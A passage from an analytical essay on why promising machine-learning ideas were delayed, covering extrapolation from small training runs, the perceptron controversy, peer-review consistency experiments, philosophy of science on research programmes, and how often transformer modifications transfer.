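The forecaster Tom Davidson replied to the Chicago team that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. He added that algorithmic progress has not slowed, although few runs are now near the largest scale. Josephson accepts the point but answers that the meaning of "small" has changed, and that most independent researchers cannot run experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. He is right that the meaning has changed. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second do 2.4 × 10²² operations, enough to train the larger 2017 transformer more than 3,000 times. University groups have to extrapolate from runs several orders of magnitude smaller than those a well-funded laboratory can use.

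DeepSeek-V3, Josephson's own example, suggests that a lab short of compute can still use ideas whose advantage appears only at large scale. The model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, compared with 30.8 million on the more powerful H100s for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek used mixture of experts and other methods that Josephson classes as scale-dependent.

### How well small runs predict large ones

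In the best case, where both curves follow their power laws exactly, two small comparisons can be enough to forecast a method's gain at large scale. Suppose a laboratory measures the gain at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations and wants to predict it at 10²⁵. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast is four times the second measurement minus three times the first. If each measurement has an independent error of 10 per cent, the forecast's error on that scale is √(4² + 3²) = 5 times as large, which is a factor of about 1.6 either way. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold gain from no gain. With errors of 30 per cent, the factor is 4.5 and the forecast is nearly useless.

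Estimating compute to within 10 per cent is difficult because, when the exponent is 0.093, an error of 1 per cent in the loss above the floor changes the estimate by about 11 per cent. The laboratory therefore has to tune both methods equally well and repeat the runs.

Extrapolating from small runs can work well for a single familiar method. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. Comparing a familiar method with a new one at large scale is harder, because nobody has yet worked out the new method's best settings.

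Optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in the weights, show what goes wrong in comparisons. AdamW, the usual choice, updates each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's table of weights as a whole and evens out the update's size across directions. Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that Muon needed half as much compute as AdamW.

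Kaiyue Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many reported gains from new optimisers came from comparing them with badly tuned rivals. They compared ten optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each one separately. Muon and similar methods were the fastest, but their speed advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times in the largest, so a test on small models alone would overstate their benefit. Comparing optimisers partway through training was also misleading, because their ranking could change as the learning rate fell towards the end. An automated laboratory that saved compute by stopping the runs that started slowly would therefore sometimes discard the best optimiser.

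Choosing training data seems to be easier. For *DataDecide* (2025), Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 text collections at several sizes, up to a billion weights. The better of two collections at 150 million weights was also better at a billion about 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. They also tried eight methods of extrapolating trends across several sizes, and none made better decisions for the same compute than picking the winner at a single small size. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, going from 150 million weights to a billion takes about 45 times as much compute. The gap between a small experiment and a leading model is far larger.

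People who train the largest models describe more failures than these figures suggest. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Some of these failures would occur even if no idea's benefit depended on scale. If a laboratory tests a hundred worthless ideas and measures the compute saved by each with an error of 10 per cent, the best will appear to save about a quarter of the compute by chance. With ten thousand ideas, the best will appear to save nearly 40 per cent. Automated research increases this overestimate by producing more candidates, but it can also repeat the best run with new random starting weights, which removes most of the overestimate and takes little extra compute.

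Proxies fail more seriously when there is no trend to extend. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers did almost nothing for DeepSeek's two early models, so extrapolating from them would predict almost no benefit at any size. A finer measure might help. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability a small model gives to the right answer predicts later benchmark results much better than whether it gets the answer right. That probability can rise for a long time before the first correct answer appears. A rise could therefore show that a stronger base model would soon produce correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward, though not how much the training would then add.

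### Data, and the models of 2026

We cannot use loss to judge whether one dataset is better than another, because loss depends on which text the model has to predict. Instead, we can train models with each year's public recipe on each year's public data and compare them on the same benchmarks. In such runs at 10¹⁹ operations, the best-known data of 2025 reduces the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with that of 2019, and the 2025 recipe reduces it by a factor of 3.7 compared with GPT-2's. Together they reduce it by a factor of about 15, which is about a third of the 44 expected from multiplying the two.

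The comparison starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest scale-dependent step. It also counts only the compute that the recipes save. Much of the work on architecture went into keeping very large training runs stable, which brings no benefit at 10¹⁹ operations. The ten benchmarks were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice.

The figure for data is still encouraging for automation. Filtering a text collection, training a small model on it and checking the score is routine work, and *DataDecide* suggests that small-scale results usually predict which data will be better at large scale. But the effect of filtering may also depend on scale. Forethought cites a paper which argues that filtering helps small models and hurts large ones, so that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs, whereas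 a large model has capacity to spare and may be harmed more by having less text to train on.

OpenAI has published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A new method whose advantage appears at large scale would speed up the fall, but so would better data or a jump in the size of training runs, and the loss alone is not enough to identify the cause.

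Anthropic gives more weight to method. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on sizing models and is now the company's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI in December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026; Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026), and some of these advanced the frontier.

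This counts against the strongest reading of Gundlach's results, in which efficiency improves mainly because budgets grow. It does not show that a laboratory with little compute could have seen the new methods' advantage. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is still nearly ten thousand times the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, and it covers only the training of a finished model, not the experiments that came before. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

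## Checking whether fashion and peer review held an idea back

If the machines, the data and whatever else an idea needed already existed, and a small test would have shown its benefit, the remaining explanation for a delay is neglect. We can easily overestimate neglect, because nearly every late success comes with an anecdote about somebody who scoffed. We therefore have to compare what the critics said with what they could have known.

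We first ask whether the critics' arguments were sound given the evidence available at the time. Next, we look for groups that had the same tools but ignored the fashion. If they succeeded early, disbelief was holding everyone else back, but if they also struggled for years, something else was missing. We then look at how opinion changed. If researchers changed their minds soon after a new result, they were probably waiting for evidence, whereas a change that came only as older researchers retired or died suggests that a lack of evidence was not the obstacle.

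### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University built the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). It had a "retina" of 400 input units, 512 association units that each combined signals from up to 40 input units, and eight output units that added up the results. Training changed only the weights leading into the output units. Rosenblatt and Marvin Minsky, who had been at school together, argued about the machine at conferences for years. In 1963 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert began to work out what such machines could not do, and in 1969 they published the book *Perceptrons*.

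The simplest example has two inputs and an output unit that should fire when exactly one of them is on. The unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, so the weights must satisfy

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, 0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, which contradicts the last condition, so no weights work. Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and θ = 0.5, the output receives 1 when one input is on, so it fires. When both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire.

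Minsky and Papert proved much more general results for perceptrons whose association units each receive signals from only part of the retina. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains two of them. A perceptron can tell whether the number of active points is odd or even only if at least one association unit receives signals from every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs units that receive signals from more points as the retina grows, and from many hundreds each on a 100 × 100 grid. A short conventional program can do either task.

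These theorems are correct, but they apply to machines with one trained layer. For networks with several, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Many readers still concluded that the book had ruled out neural networks of every kind. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

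David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He added that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single trained layer as a first step. Both points were fair, but Block had no working alternative to show, and he admitted that work on four-layer perceptrons had been difficult.

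### Who had already left

Two of the three main American neural network projects had ended before *Perceptrons* came out, so the book could have caused only part of the decline. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved on to adaptive filters and antennas by the mid-1960s. A team at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, then spent up to two years persuading ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for a mobile robot instead. Both groups had tried and failed to train networks with several layers.

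Rosenblatt carried on with little money. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR at the time, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before 1969. ONR could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions. Growth in American science funding had slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget limited the Pentagon to funding research with direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Marshall Yovits, who had managed the original ONR grant, doubted that a bigger machine would have achieved anything.

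Rivalry over money did influence the attack. Papert later acknowledged some hostility behind the book, and that he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting funds and effort. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many*, he retold the story as a version of Snow White. Symbolic AI is a jealous sister who wants Lord DARPA's research funds for herself (DARPA is ARPA's later name), and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill her rival.

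Olazaran goes further and argues that the evidence did not compel the field to abandon neural networks. But his method assumes that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so it could hardly have led him to conclude that the evidence settled the matter. His interviews also support a simpler explanation for much of the decline. The people keenest on multilayer networks could not train them, because that required backpropagation, and nobody had an efficient general version of it until about 1970.

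After that, the evidence that the idea was neglected is much stronger, because Werbos offered the method to people who turned it down, including Minsky. A few researchers, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, worked on neural networks through the 1970s, far from the main centres of AI. The controversy had left few people who would have recognised the value of Werbos's method. Minsky and Papert were still active when the 1986 results revived the field, and they published a new edition of their book two years later, so the revival did not depend on their departure.

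### The case for support vector machines

Neural networks went out of fashion again in the mid-1990s, and this time they had a strong competitor. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples by choosing the weights w and constant b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on the class of example i. The first term makes the gap between the classes as wide as possible, the sum penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets the balance between the two. Every local minimum of this function is also a global minimum, so training reliably finds the best boundary. Training a neural network could end in a poor solution, and getting a good one took a lot of skill and patience.

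A support vector machine draws curved boundaries by comparing every pair of training examples with a similarity function, which is manageable for small datasets. The 7,291 digits in LeCun's 1989 training set make about 53 million ordered pairs, but AlexNet's 1.2 million images would make 1.4 trillion. The method was therefore most advantageous on the datasets people had in the 1990s.

Even then, neural networks were not clearly worse than support vector machines. On the MNIST digits, the best support vector machine of 2002 misclassified 0.56 per cent of the test set, and a convolutional network from Microsoft misclassified 0.4 per cent in 2003. That difference of 16 digits out of 10,000 was hardly a reason to give up support vector machines, which were easier to use and had better theory behind them. The position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh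 and colleagues, 2026) calls the field's switch to support vector machines "locally rational but ultimately misleading". That seems right for small datasets. The weaker part of the case against neural networks was the assumption that they would do no better with far more data, which hardly anybody had tested.

### The groups that persisted

A few laboratories kept working on neural networks, including Hinton's in Toronto, LeCun's in New York, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Schmidhuber's in Switzerland. From 2004 the Canadian research organisation CIFAR funded a programme that brought several of these researchers together. In 2009 Hinton's group used Nvidia's graphics cards to train a network to recognise speech, and according to Understanding AI he told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy them. In a 2010 talk, *Learning Deep Hierarchies of Visual Features*, LeCun argued that researchers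 already knew how to train a good classifier once they had good features, and that the next challenge was learning the features themselves.

These groups believed in neural networks and could use the same computers and public datasets as everyone else, yet they had no decisive result on large photographs until 2012. For most of the period, then, disbelief cannot have been the main obstacle. Disbelief did reduce the number of people looking for a solution. With ten times as many researchers, the field might have discovered the benefits of ReLU, or of training on graphics cards, a few years sooner.

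Computer vision researchers changed their minds quickly after AlexNet's result. Fei-Fei Li recalls that most of them had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room in Florence in October 2012, and within months Google had paid $44 million for the company that he, Hinton and Sutskever had formed. In June 2015, convolutional network architectures were the topic of one of the two opening talk sessions at CVPR, a leading vision conference (*Official Program for CVPR 2015*). That was less than three years after the Florence presentation, too soon for one generation of researchers to have replaced another. An influx of newcomers explains part of the shift, but established researchers such as Li had also changed their minds.

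### Famous rejections

People most often cite stories about rejected papers as evidence that peer review holds ideas back. Three of these stories come up repeatedly, and in each case the delay was short.

Word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) learned good lists from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Tomas Mikolov wrote ten years later that the ICLR conference had rejected the paper, although it accepted about 70 per cent of submissions that year. The bibliography dblp lists the paper as a workshop poster, which is consistent with his account. But the follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, appeared later in 2013 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and by then people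 were already using word2vec.

Knowledge distillation trains a small network to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean submitted their paper on it to NeurIPS in 2014, and Dean has said that the conference rejected it as unlikely to have much impact. The reviewers may not have given that prediction much thought. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reproduces that year's review form, which offered only two choices for impact. The lower one began "This work is incremental and unlikely to have much impact". Calling the work incremental was also defensible, since Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil had published a similar technique in 2006. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean presented their paper at a workshop that December and put it online three months later.

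LeCun's case is better evidence of fashion. Early in 2012 he wrote to the organisers of the CVPR vision conference to withdraw a paper on labelling every part of a scene. He said the system beat all published results on three standard datasets and was much faster than its competitors. Its features were entirely learned, and he complained that the reviewers had counted this against it. If so, they were objecting to the kind of method despite its results, as we would expect from prejudice. But this is only LeCun's account, and ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper the same year.

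### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has run two experiments that help show how often reviewers misjudge a paper, which anecdotes cannot do. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat in 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that a paper had a duplicate. In both years the conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless somebody found a fatal flaw.

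| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Duplicated papers in the results | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

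About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run its review again. The two committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable, because in a related survey even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

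The growth in submissions does not seem to have made peer review more random. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from ICLR to estimate how often a second committee would have reversed a decision. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 are between 20 and 25 per cent, with no reliable trend, although submissions rose from 489 to 11,663. They are probably a little low, because when the method was tested on the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9 per cent disagreement and the true figure was 26.6 per cent.

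Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had practically no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, so reviewers were somewhat better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. The failure is smaller than the first figure suggests, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and so little variation weakens any correlation. Still, the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They do not name it, but the distillation paper is an obvious candidate.

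Random errors of this kind cause only short delays, because machine learning has several big conferences a year and authors can resubmit. If a good paper has a 50 per cent chance at each conference, the chance that at least one of four accepts it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 published elsewhere and another 253 online.

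Shared prejudice is a more serious problem than inconsistency between reviewers. If every committee dislikes neural networks and gives a paper on them a 5 per cent chance, the paper has only a 19 per cent chance of being accepted at least once in four submissions. The NeurIPS experiments cannot detect this prejudice because both committees came from the same community, and two committees that always rejected neural networks would agree perfectly on those papers. A low disagreement rate is therefore not evidence that reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argue that, if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for those mistakes to be inconsistent.

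### Large fields and the deaths of leaders

Two studies of science as a whole suggest where shared beliefs might come from. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on already famous papers, the list of most-cited papers changes more slowly, and a new paper becomes less likely to ever join it. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read rely on ideas everyone knows, which makes it hard for a new idea to get sustained attention.

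This does not explain why machine learning neglected neural networks before 2012, when the field was small. It fits the present better, though the transformer spread in two years through a field that was already growing fast. That may be because ideas in machine learning are easy to test. Someone with too many papers to read can still run published code and see whether the score improves. But if automated research multiplies the number of papers, each one will be harder to notice, and somebody, or some system, will still have to choose which papers to test, even if the test is good.

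In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) compared the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialities whose leaders lived. After a death, the leader's collaborators published much less in the area. People who had never worked with the leader published about 8 per cent more, which suggests that outsiders had been staying away while the leader was alive. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

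In the cases above, machine learning seems to differ from the life sciences, because the revival of 1986 and the conversion of 2012 both happened while the old leaders were alive and working. Krizhevsky needed two graphics cards and a public competition to challenge the established view, while a life scientist usually needs a grant and a laboratory. Azoulay's finding about collaborators may apply more closely to machine learning. Rosenblatt led the weaker side, and his death removed the main perceptron project without opening the field to anyone. The same effect could exist today inside a company where one research director decides which ideas get a large share of the compute, but we can't tell from Azoulay's data.

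### Benchmarks as gatekeepers

A benchmark is a standard test with a score, such as the ImageNet competition. Before the late 1980s AI had few of them, which is one reason the perceptron dispute depended so much on reputation and funding. Lotfi and colleagues describe how DARPA and other funders then pushed the field towards shared datasets and automatic scoring. They accept that this has been very productive, but argue that it has a hidden drawback. A field that rewards only high scores gives no support in the meantime to an idea that might become valuable later.

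Researchers tried neural networks for machine translation in 1997, but statistical systems had years of tuning behind them and continued to win until about 2014. A new method had to match all of that engineering to look competitive, even if its underlying idea was better. A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. Diffusion models made the best pictures, but likelihood scores gave researchers little reason to pursue them.

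However, the examples do not isolate the effect of benchmarks. Neural translation in 1997 also lacked computing power, data and several later techniques, so it might have been delayed just as long in a more tolerant field. Lotfi and colleagues also discuss the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which one reviewer thought might not be strong enough for NeurIPS. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that disappeared for good.

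Benchmarks can also end neglect. Li's competition gave an unpopular method a fair comparison, and AlexNet's lead was hard to dismiss. This suggests a way to tell whether prejudice or the benchmark is causing the neglect of an unfashionable method. The cause is prejudice if the method already wins on the accepted benchmark and researchers still ignore it, and the benchmark if the method loses there but would win on a measure people care about more. LeCun's 2012 paper was, by his account, a case of prejudice, and diffusion models before 2020 were close to a case of a faulty benchmark.

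### When neglect was reasonable

An obvious objection is that most researchers were right to avoid neural networks. Most unfashionable ideas deserve to be unpopular, and neural networks were troublesome while support vector machines worked. A student with four years to finish a doctorate had good reason to choose the safer method.

But a choice that is sensible for each researcher can still be bad for the field. Suppose a thousand researchers have to choose between two methods, and the evidence gives the popular one an 80 per cent chance of being better. If they all want to work on the better method, they will all choose the popular one, and nobody will work on the other, although it has a one in five chance of being better. Moving fifty people to it would take only 5 per cent of the researchers away from the popular method. Lotfi and colleagues cite models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman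 in which communities that share their results less freely take longer to agree but are more likely to reach the right answer, partly because their members do not all abandon the alternative at once.

We should therefore count an idea as neglected only in the years when a feasible test would have changed a fair-minded critic's view, and either nobody ran it or people ignored the result. A majority preference for another approach is not enough. By this standard, the clearest cases are backpropagation for much of 1970 to 1986 and computer vision in the two years before AlexNet.

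### Fashions that AI researchers could inherit

Automated research would remove some causes of neglect, since an AI system doesn't have to finish a doctorate or protect a reputation. But a language model learns from what people have written, so its initial assessment of an idea will tend to reflect how they described it. If a model had been trained on everything published up to 2008, its training data would have contained many claims that neural networks get stuck in poor solutions and that support vector machines do not. The data would also have included few reports of failed experiments, making it hard for the model to tell ideas that people had tested and rejected from ideas that nobody had tried.

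Some evidence suggests that AI narrows research, but it concerns people who use AI tools. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers, which found that such tools increase each scientist's output but reduce the range of topics scientists study as a group. The tools may simply attract people to subjects with plenty of data. An autonomous system that learns from the results of its own experiments could also correct what it had read.

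To test whether an AI reviewer has inherited fashions from its training text, we can give it two copies of a paper, attributing the same results to a fashionable method in one and an unfashionable method in the other. Any consistent difference in the scores is prejudice, or at least a judgement that the results do not justify. Repeating the test with models trained only on text from before a chosen date would show whether the prejudice follows the fashions of the period.

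Using one model for all the judging would make any bias harder to escape. Human reviewers disagree so much that a good paper usually gets through somewhere. A thousand copies of the same model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so an idea that one copy rejects could be rejected by all of them, and their high agreement would look like reliability. Using several differently trained models would help only if their judgments differed, which is doubtful when their training data includes the same papers.

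Random selection would not depend on anyone's opinion. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences use it to choose among papers of similar quality that have passed a basic check. An automated laboratory could go further and use, say, 5 per cent of its compute to test ideas drawn at random from those its judge had ranked low. Most of these runs would find nothing, but together they would let the laboratory estimate how often its judge rejects ideas that work, at least among ideas a small experiment can test.

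## Judging whether an idea's value could have been seen earlier

Even with spare computers and no prejudices, researchers have to choose which ideas to test before anyone knows the results. If nobody could have chosen well, a long delay is not evidence of bad judgement, and faster experiments would help only by letting researchers try more ideas blindly. Fifty years ago, philosophers of science debated whether researchers can make such choices well, and their debate supplies the best general case for pessimism. More recently, researchers have begun to measure foresight by asking people and language models to predict experimental results.

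### A standard without a deadline

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought we should judge research programmes, meaning series of theories that share a core of assumptions, rather than single theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that when an observation contradicts the latest theory, supporters keep the core and change the less important assumptions around it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the changed theories predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain failures away.

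Newton's programme shows how hard it is to tell which is happening. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had calculated. Mercury's orbit turned 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws predicted, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Patel points out in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* that the second proposal was as reasonable as the first when astronomers made it.

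Paul Feyerabend criticised Lakatos's standard in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He argued that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to enter a long period of success, so the standard can guide scientists' decisions only if it comes with a time limit. But he thought any limit would be arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists which to abandon. Feyerabend thought that a standard under which scientists never have to abandon a programme was hardly different from having no standard.

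For example, Lakatos himself helped with a 1974 paper that called a research programme in psychology degenerating. The programme tried to explain differences between groups' IQ scores by their environments. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen too much from one generation to the next for heredity to be the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as putting the environmental programme in the lead.

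Neural networks are a good example of Feyerabend's objection. A funder who gave them twenty years from the 1986 *Nature* paper would have stopped funding them in 2006, six years before AlexNet. A programme's record also depends on how much effort it has received. Lakatos accepted that the rival programme with more creative talent would probably win, and that a brilliant school with enough money might push almost any programme ahead. A poor record in an unpopular field is therefore weak evidence against its ideas.

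### What astronomers could have known in 1543

Patel and the quantum computing pioneer Michael Nielsen applied this problem to AI in a 2026 interview on the podcast Dwarkesh. Their main example is again Copernicus. A judge at the time who considered only accuracy would have chosen Ptolemy, and so would an AI system trained to maximise accuracy.

Even so, there was some evidence for Copernicus in 1543. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Copernicus's arrangement produces this effect automatically, whereas Ptolemy had to add it separately. Copernicus's arrangement also implied that Venus should have phases like the Moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. After Copernicus, Tycho Brahe proposed a compromise in which the Sun circled the Earth and the other planets circled the Sun, and it implied both facts too. Astronomers ruled it out only in 1838, when they measured a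 shift in the stars' positions.

Lakatos and Elie Zahar argued that Copernicus's programme nevertheless deserved to replace Ptolemy's. They used a revised standard, under which an already known fact counts as a new prediction if nobody designed the programme's core to explain it. By their argument, an early judge would do better to ask which model explains things it was not built to explain than which model fits best. But they were writing more than four centuries later, already knowing which programme had won.

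Physicists also made a good judgement about special relativity before the decisive measurement. Hendrik Lorentz had its mathematics before Einstein but interpreted it as the effect of moving through an invisible medium, the ether. According to Nielsen, clear evidence that time itself slows for fast-moving particles came only in about 1940, long after most physicists had sided with Einstein. But he doubts that anyone can turn such judgement into a procedure, because scientists already apply the methods that worked before and so get stuck where those methods fail. If he is right, an AI system that learns research taste from past successes will be least reliable when a field most needs a new idea.

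Patel concludes that science needs people who will defend unpromising programmes for decades. He cites William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that all atomic weights are whole numbers. Chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.5, which seemed to refute him until researchers realised a century later that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes. But most stubborn researchers are wrong, and Prout is famous because he turned out to be partly right.

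### Where an experiment takes days

A failed test never contradicts one assumption alone. Lakatos gives the example of a thread that should break under a weight of one pound but holds two. The theory of threads may be wrong, but the scales may also be faulty, or a hidden magnet may be holding up the weight. A failed training run is just as ambiguous. The idea may be bad, but the code may also have a bug, the step size may be wrong, the network may be too small, or the idea may work only when combined with another technique that nobody has tried.

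In machine learning, though, researchers can check many of these excuses quickly. Trying ten step sizes on a small network takes an afternoon, while the astronomers who looked for Vulcan needed better telescopes or an eclipse. Within a week or two, a careful group can rule out nearly every excuse except a network that is too small and a missing complement. These two account for much of the delay to AlexNet, diffusion models and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Patel's argument therefore applies to machine learning mainly where an idea needs more scale than its testers have, or a complement they lack.

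Using a benchmark still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide what to measure. The likelihood scores of diffusion models are an example.

Feyerabend's objection that there is no deadline for giving up on an idea matters less when a second test is cheap. A laboratory can drop an idea, keep the code, and run it again when computing costs a tenth as much or when somebody publishes a method likely to work well with it. At a tenth of the price, a second test with ten times the compute costs no more than the first. The laboratory then needs a rule for when to try again, which is easier to write than a rule for when to give up permanently.

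Lakatos and Zahar's revised standard is also easy to apply. A technique passes something like their test if it helps on other tasks, in other people's code, because success only on the task its inventors tuned it for explains nothing new. The transformer passed within about a year, when it went from translation to the general language tasks on which Google tested BERT.

### A fairly good test of a thousand ideas

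If valuable ideas are rare, most ideas that pass even a good early test will not be valuable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 ideas are valuable, and a test passes 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It passes 8 valuable ideas and 99 others, so an idea that passes has only about a 7.5 per cent chance of being valuable.

In general, a pass multiplies the odds that an idea is valuable by the ratio of the two pass rates, here 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds go from 10 : 990 to 80 : 990. If the ideas that pass go through further tests with the same error rates, and the errors are independent, the numbers improve quickly:

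| Stage | Valuable ideas left | Worthless ideas left | Share valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one test | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| After two tests | 6.4 | 9.9 | 39% |
| After three tests | 5.1 | 1.0 | 84% |

The whole process takes about 1,120 tests, only slightly more than the first round alone, but it loses half of the valuable ideas. It also depends heavily on the tests being independent. A technique that helps only large networks will fail every small-scale test, however often a laboratory repeats it, and a faulty benchmark will pass the same worthless ideas each time.

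Eight of the ten valuable ideas had promising early results, but so did 99 ideas that led nowhere. Such results are therefore not enough to show that a field ignored clear evidence. To show that a field should have recognised an idea earlier, a historian has to show that the early evidence for it was better than the evidence for competing ideas that were forgotten.

The conclusion changes if good ideas are more common. If 100 of the 1,000 ideas are valuable, the same test passes 80 valuable ideas and 90 worthless ones, so nearly half of the ideas that pass are valuable. We therefore need to estimate how often proposed ideas work.

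### How often a change to the transformer helps

The transformer is a good place to look for this base rate because researchers have proposed many improvements to it, yet the most widely used versions have changed little. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 of these proposals in shared code with one training recipe, on a model of about 220 million weights. Most gave no reliable improvement. The results suggested that many changes had helped only in the code and on the tasks their inventors used. The paper also considered whether the original design was nearly perfect, but the results supported that explanation less.

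Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer ideas and a larger model in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They trained networks of 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens and scored them on twelve standard language tests. They tested 19 changes or combinations of changes, which they count as 20 methods by including the unmodified model. To see how much scores vary by chance, they trained the unmodified model three times from different random starts. Its average score was 48.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

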